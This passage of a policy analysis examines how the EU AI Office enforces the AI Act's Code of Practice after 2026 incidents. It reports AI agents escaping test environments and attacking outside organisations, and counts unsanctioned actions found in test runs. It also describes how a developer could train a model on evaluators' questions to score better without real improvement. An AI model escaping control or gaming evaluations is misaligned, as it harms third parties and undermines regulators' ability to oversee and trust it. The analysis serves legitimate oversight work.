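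Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations conflicts slightly with the Code, which generally requires independent evaluation before a release. Stopping tests that might harm outsiders was sensible, but if Anthropic had released a new model during the halt, the AI Office would have been right to ask who had tested it.

The reported reasons for the pauses concern security and control of the models, and do not include the Code or EU law. OpenAI measured Astra against the critical level in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but this is only weak evidence that the law played no part, because OpenAI's compliance framework draws on the same policy and a single decision could serve both. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the Commission was in touch with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. Those talks may have influenced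 some decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic had plenty of other motives. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another hack would have frightened investors. Current and former employees of AI companies were publicly warning about uncontrolled AI. The organisations the agents had attacked might sue. And many people at both companies were probably alarmed by what their models had done, which would be reason enough by itself.

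### Would they have paused without the Code?

The best available comparison is Meta, which has not signed the Code. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. So a large developer can hold back a model without signing the Code. One delay at one company is weak evidence, though, and because Meta is still subject to the Act, the delay can't show what developers would do without any EU law.

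Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the Code influences a company's decisions about safety, and expects a company it influences to pause after a serious breach 90% of the time. If other companies would pause 80% of the time, because of investors, lawsuits and their own conscience, then a pause should raise the 50% only to 53% (0.45 / 0.85). If other companies would pause just 10% of the time, it should rise to 90%. After a summer of public hacks, pauses were not unlikely even without the Code, so they are not strong evidence of the Code's influence.

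Counting incidents doesn't work much better. Anthropic found three in more than 140,000 runs, or about 0.002%, while the AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The tests and definitions differed, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic tests more safely or missed most of its incidents. But it shows how much a count depends on what people test and how hard they look for incidents afterwards. A developer that never reviewed its logs would have no incidents to report, so Anthropic deserves credit for reviewing its logs, even though the results were embarrassing.

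Companies' reports to the European Commission are better evidence of the law's influence than the pauses are. A company could stop a training run because it fears lawsuits or bad press, but those fears hardly explain why it would notify the Commission before telling the public. The Act and the Code are the obvious reasons for doing that. This evidence is weakest for the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway. It is stronger for Anthropic, which searched for incidents and told the Commission what it had found. It would have been stronger still if OpenAI had volunteered a report about the wiki or RubyGems before any outsider noticed.

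## Can the AI Office tell compliance on paper from reduced risk?

The AI Office has the legal powers to look well beyond the documents a signatory sends it. It can demand the records behind a claim, run its own tests on a model and require changes. But by early December 2026, it had publicly used only its power to ask questions, and the answers can't reveal more than the companies know about their own models.

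### How a supervisor could end up checking the wording

The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. This saves work for everyone, but checking adherence can easily turn into checking documents. An official with a Model Report and a list of the Code's measures can confirm in a day that the company has written something under every heading. The official needs specialists, computing power and access to the model to find out whether what the company wrote is true. Company L, the hypothetical developer that followed the letter of the Code, would pass the document check even though its safeguards would fail a serious test. If the AI Office rarely runs such tests, companies have less reason to spend money on safeguards that would pass them.

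In its answers on enforcement, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and providers a "first tool of choice". It has held these talks since 2025 and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

In a meeting, an engineer may mention a problem that a lawyer would have cut from a report, and an official can ask on the spot why a test lasted only two days. But these talks are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed anything. The AI Office's formal powers matter even when it doesn't use them, because a company will presumably answer more fully if it knows that the office could demand the information anyway.

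| Tool | What it can add to a Model Report | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Raw results, internal records, answers on points the report left out | Staff who know what to ask for |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | How the model behaves under tests the company didn't choose | Testers, computing power, deep access to the model |
| Required measures (Article 93) | No new facts, but consequences for what the AI Office finds | Evidence that would hold up in court |
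| Scientific panel | Warnings about risks that no company has reported | Independent experts with time and good data |
| Whistleblower and complaint tools | What employees and customers know and the company didn't write | Confidentiality, and staff to check the claims |
| Signatory Taskforce | How differently companies read the same measure | Companies willing to talk in front of competitors |

### Asking, testing and requiring changes

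According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A company can be fined for a misleading answer even if its model turns out to be safe. The AI Office could request the full log of a test when the Model Report contains five samples from it. It could also ask Company L whether anyone had tried to invent new attacks on its safeguards, and L would have to say that nobody had, which it avoided mentioning in its report.

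If nobody has run a test, the AI Office can't get the result by requesting information and must evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it may do so to judge compliance when the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground doesn't depend on the Code, so the AI Office can test a model even if its provider followed every measure.

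The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies what access the Commission can demand. This includes access to the company's programming interface, the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can use, and more. It can also set minimum speeds so that a company can't frustrate the tests with a slow connection.

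The Commission can also tell the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the company could read the evaluators' questions and train its model to handle them well, and the model would then do better in the next evaluation without improving for other users.

A small evaluation can expose a false claim. Suppose a company reports that its safeguards fail against 2% of attacks, but the true figure for attacks it hasn't seen is 10%. The AI Office tries 50 new attacks and decides to investigate further if at least four succeed. If the attacks are independent, the AI Office will catch the problem about 75% of the time. If the company's figure were right, the AI Office would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time. The hard part is finding people who can invent 50 attacks that the company hasn't already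 blocked.

The Commission can appoint independent experts for this, either from its scientific panel or through an open call. It has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many people who know how to test a frontier model have presumably worked with a developer recently. The Commission can still appoint them, since it only has to take such ties into account. The company can object to an appointment if it gives reasons.

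The most obvious limit is staff. The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story. Even if all 38 worked only on the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk models, there would be between two and eight people per provider. They also have to supervise other companies and enforce other rules.

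The Commission is trying to build its own capacity to test models. In September it was working on secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German technology site Heise. It did not say which models it would test. According to the Commission's published answers, a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety has a separate lot, or contract, for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. Given the summer's escapes, anyone evaluating agents needs a test environment at least as isolated as the developers believed theirs were.

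If an evaluation goes badly, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. In the Act as adopted, the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only where its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If it never tested models, it could still fine companies for late or misleading documents, but it would struggle to make them improve their safeguards. Its enforcement would then shift towards paperwork, even if its officials wanted to focus on reducing risk.

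In urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures on prima facie evidence of an infringement, particularly to keep a model off the market. A company can also end a case by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

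### People who might know more

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Panel member Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, so he knows better than almost anyone what the drafters meant. It may be harder for him to conclude that a measure he helped write doesn't work, but the other 59 members can still reach that conclusion.

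The panel can compare developers, whereas a Model Report covers one company's model. A researcher who follows the whole field may notice that a new attack works on every developer's models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the panel met on 9 October to discuss agents that had escaped control, including cases at Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models. But the panel's usefulness depends on how much confidential material the AI Office shares with it, because experts who see only published research will miss the same things as everyone else.

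Employees know things that no outside scientist could find. One of Company L's testers, for example, would know that the team spent most of its 20 days building the test. The whistleblower tool lets that tester tell the AI Office confidentially, and the Commission can also interview staff during an investigation. A report from an employee is probably the easiest way to discover that a document is misleading. But most frontier developers are based in the United States, and an engineer there may doubt that a European authority could protect their job.

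Businesses that build products on a model have a separate right to complain under Article 89. They see how the model behaves with real customers, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. But they may not want to accuse a developer whose model they depend on. The general complaint tool may be more useful for independent researchers, such as those who uncovered the German wiki and RubyGems cases.

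The Signatory Taskforce is better at settling what the Code means than at finding out what companies do. The AI Office used the Taskforce's July meeting to announce a strict position on marginal risk. If three companies object to the same reading of a measure, the AI Office also learns which measure to look into. But no company will admit in front of its rivals that its safeguards are weak, and companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, are not members.

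### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, citing Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote the following weekend.

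Accounts also differ on which companies received which questions. Euractiv and Mondaq write that more than 30 companies got the questions on copyright and training data. But according to an AFP story in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission gave that figure on 1 September for the requests as a whole, and its spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a spokesman had described the requests in much the same way a few days earlier.

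So "more than 30" is probably the total number of recipients. The accounts are consistent if most recipients got the questions on training data and a smaller group also got questions on safety. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55, which supports this reading. The Commission hasn't published the size of the smaller group or any names.

According to Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv, the requests covered four subjects:

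- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, above all against people or AI systems stealing a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release;
- how they comply with EU copyright rules, including the public summary of training data that the Act requires.

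The questions on training data went to developers that hadn't published the summary or hadn't answered informal requests about copyright. This part of the exercise was close to a document check, which is appropriate because the duty is to publish a document.

The safety questions could reveal more, depending on their wording. Asking how many users a company blocked last quarter for seeking help with weapons, and how it found them, would show whether its monitoring works, while asking how it monitors its model would only produce a description of the process. The questions on external evaluation look the most promising, because the AI Office can ask the evaluators whether they got the access the company describes. The Commission hasn't published the questionnaires, so outsiders can't judge how precise the questions were.

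Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act requires the use of external experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 doesn't mention external experts, but the Code calls for them, with exceptions. She may have been simplifying for reporters, but her remark suggests that the Commission already uses the Code's longer text to interpret the Act's short duties. This gives officials something specific to enforce, but it again raises the danger that they will check whether a company followed the text and overlook whether it reduced the risk.

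### Did signing make a difference?

Nothing public shows that the AI Office treated signatories more gently. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the request on safety did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. That suggests the AI Office chose recipients by how much it already knew about them. Signatories may have benefited indirectly, since they send the AI Office documents and are probably more used to talking to it. In November, though, she said the August request had gone to all the main AI companies, so few providers may have been left out.

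Signing the code did not exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from information requests. In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent them requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews, linked these to the summer's hacks. The subjects match those of the August requests, so she was probably describing the same ones. A request for information comes before a formal proceeding and may never lead to one, though some outlets called this an investigation.

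By November, all the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office sent further, more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since.

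These are good questions because they concern events and corrections, so a company can't answer them by pointing to a policy. The reason for them is less encouraging, since Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, another questionnaire will help only after the companies have searched their logs, as Anthropic did in July.

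Virkkunen told the journalists that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations can follow. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, required measure under Article 93, formal proceeding or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time for a new supervisor, and the AI Office may have done more in private, but there is no public example yet of it checking a signatory's account of a model by testing the model itself.

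### Reports that are hard to compare

Even if Model Reports are honest, the AI Office might not be able to tell which model is more dangerous. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that the current requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare.

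The format in which companies report results can make their models hard to compare. In a hypothetical example, two companies study how far their models help beginners with laboratory tasks. The beginners' success rate rises from 20% to 30% at the first company and from 5% to 10% at the second. The first company has the larger increase in percentage points (10 against five), but the second has the larger relative increase (100% against 50%). If each company chooses the figure that looks better, the first will report a gain of 10 points and the second a doubling, and an official with only those two numbers can't rank the models. The tasks and the beginners may also differ between the two studies.

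GovAI identifies two further problems. Evaluations have mostly covered the standard public release, and have less consistently covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that the public doesn't get. Company R, the careful developer in the earlier example, relied on such a programme for its most detailed biology answers, so an evaluation of the public version would have missed them. The second problem is that the AI Office has limited insight into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological findings.

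The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Providers should:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release;
- report how well their safeguards perform and withstand misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps users with biological tasks.

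The AI Office could most easily check the responses that a company names in its Framework. If a Framework says that reaching a threshold triggers identity checks for certain users, an official without training in biology can find out whether the company introduced them. A standard reporting format would make comparisons easier, and is safer than a standard test because companies could prepare their models for a fixed test until it no longer measured anything useful. With a common format, they could still improve their methods as long as they reported the same basic figures.

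Many of GovAI's recommendations fit within the current Code because they describe how to meet requirements that the Code sets out in general terms. Others depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The recommendations would produce better evidence, but most of it would still come from the companies, so the AI Office would need to run its own tests to check at least a sample.

### Showing where a company used its judgement

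A standard format wouldn't reveal every choice behind a number. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published report on GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused to attempt a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but the report doesn't identify it as a choice.

How a company scores refusals can greatly change the result. Company L's model answered 26 of 50 questions correctly, or 52%, which was below the 60% threshold. If ten of the other answers were refusals and L had counted them as correct, as OpenAI did, the result would have been 72% and L would have needed new safeguards.

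Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which such decisions arise. Companies would record what they decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office wouldn't prescribe the answer, but it could see when one company decides differently from the others and ask why. She wants this added to the next revision of the Code, and argues that a first version of the list could start from documents companies have already published.

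The proposal would take little work and would help with the kind of judgement that separates Company L from Company R. One objection is that it adds another document, and a company could satisfy the requirement by writing "we took a precautionary approach" at every point without revealing anything. The list works well for scoring refusals, where there are only a few options, but much less well for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, since every company will describe its own answer as responsible. Companies would also have to keep some choices about safeguards confidential to avoid helping attackers.

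### EU teams inside the laboratories

Hungary has proposed much more intrusive oversight. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could join a developer's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow down or stop work on a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, says companies' voluntary commitments are not enough.

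A team on site could see what never reaches a Model Report, such as the tests that the company dropped or the argument that took place before a release. It could also ask about the isolation of a test before the test begins, which would have been useful in July. The objections are serious, though:

- The legal basis is doubtful, because the Commission doesn't intend to apply the rules to a model that stays inside its tests, according to an official quoted by Punto Informatico. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the provision on interim measures also assumes that it can act before a model reaches the market. Stopping a company's research goes considerably further and would probably need a new law.
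- Most of the laboratories are outside the EU. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't station officials in California without the company's consent, and the US administration already objects to the much milder Code.
- Experts who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to see its problems as the staff do. If they raised no objection to a model that later caused harm, the company would cite their silence in its defence.
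- Every additional person with access to unreleased models is a possible security risk. Hungary seems to accept this, since it wants evaluators with prior vetting and security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

Martino Lena adds that access alone doesn't solve the problem, because more experts would still be judging the model by standards the provider set.

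A voluntary version may come sooner. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, only days after it gave the UK's AI Security Institute no pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model, as Martino Lena points out. The two decisions show how much depends on a company's goodwill at the time, and a company can also ask the evaluators it invited to leave.

Finland and Estonia have made a less ambitious request, for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. This seems the most practical proposal because it would strengthen a power the Commission already has. EU ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December against the background of Hungary's plan, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. They called for closer international cooperation but did not announce a team.

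### What a revision of the Code could change

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about summer 2027. The European Commission says the Office can propose updates earlier if technology, the risks or experience with the rules warrant them.

The review could turn several of these ideas into measures by introducing a common format for results, requiring a named response at every risk tier, and obliging companies to record their main judgements. The incidents of 2026 also suggest setting a standard for isolating models that companies test without safeguards, and requiring reports of escapes that cause no damage. The review could also bring back a few of the indicators that the drafters dropped in 2025, chosen this time so that a company can't meet them without doing the safety work. One candidate is the share of new attacks that independent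 testers get past the safeguards.

Signatories can resist a stricter version of the code by refusing to sign it, because the AI Office can only invite them to do so. The Commission hasn't explained whether the old version would still help a company that refuses to show compliance. But the AI Office could still measure that company against the stricter text, which weakens the threat of refusal.

Guidance would be quicker because the AI Office can clarify what existing words such as "appropriate" require without asking anyone to sign again. It could publish guidance on a reporting format for biological risk within months. But it can't use guidance to add a duty that neither the Act nor the Code contains. It has to persuade the signatories to accept a new duty, and its case would be stronger if its own tests showed that models that complied with the current text were still unsafe.
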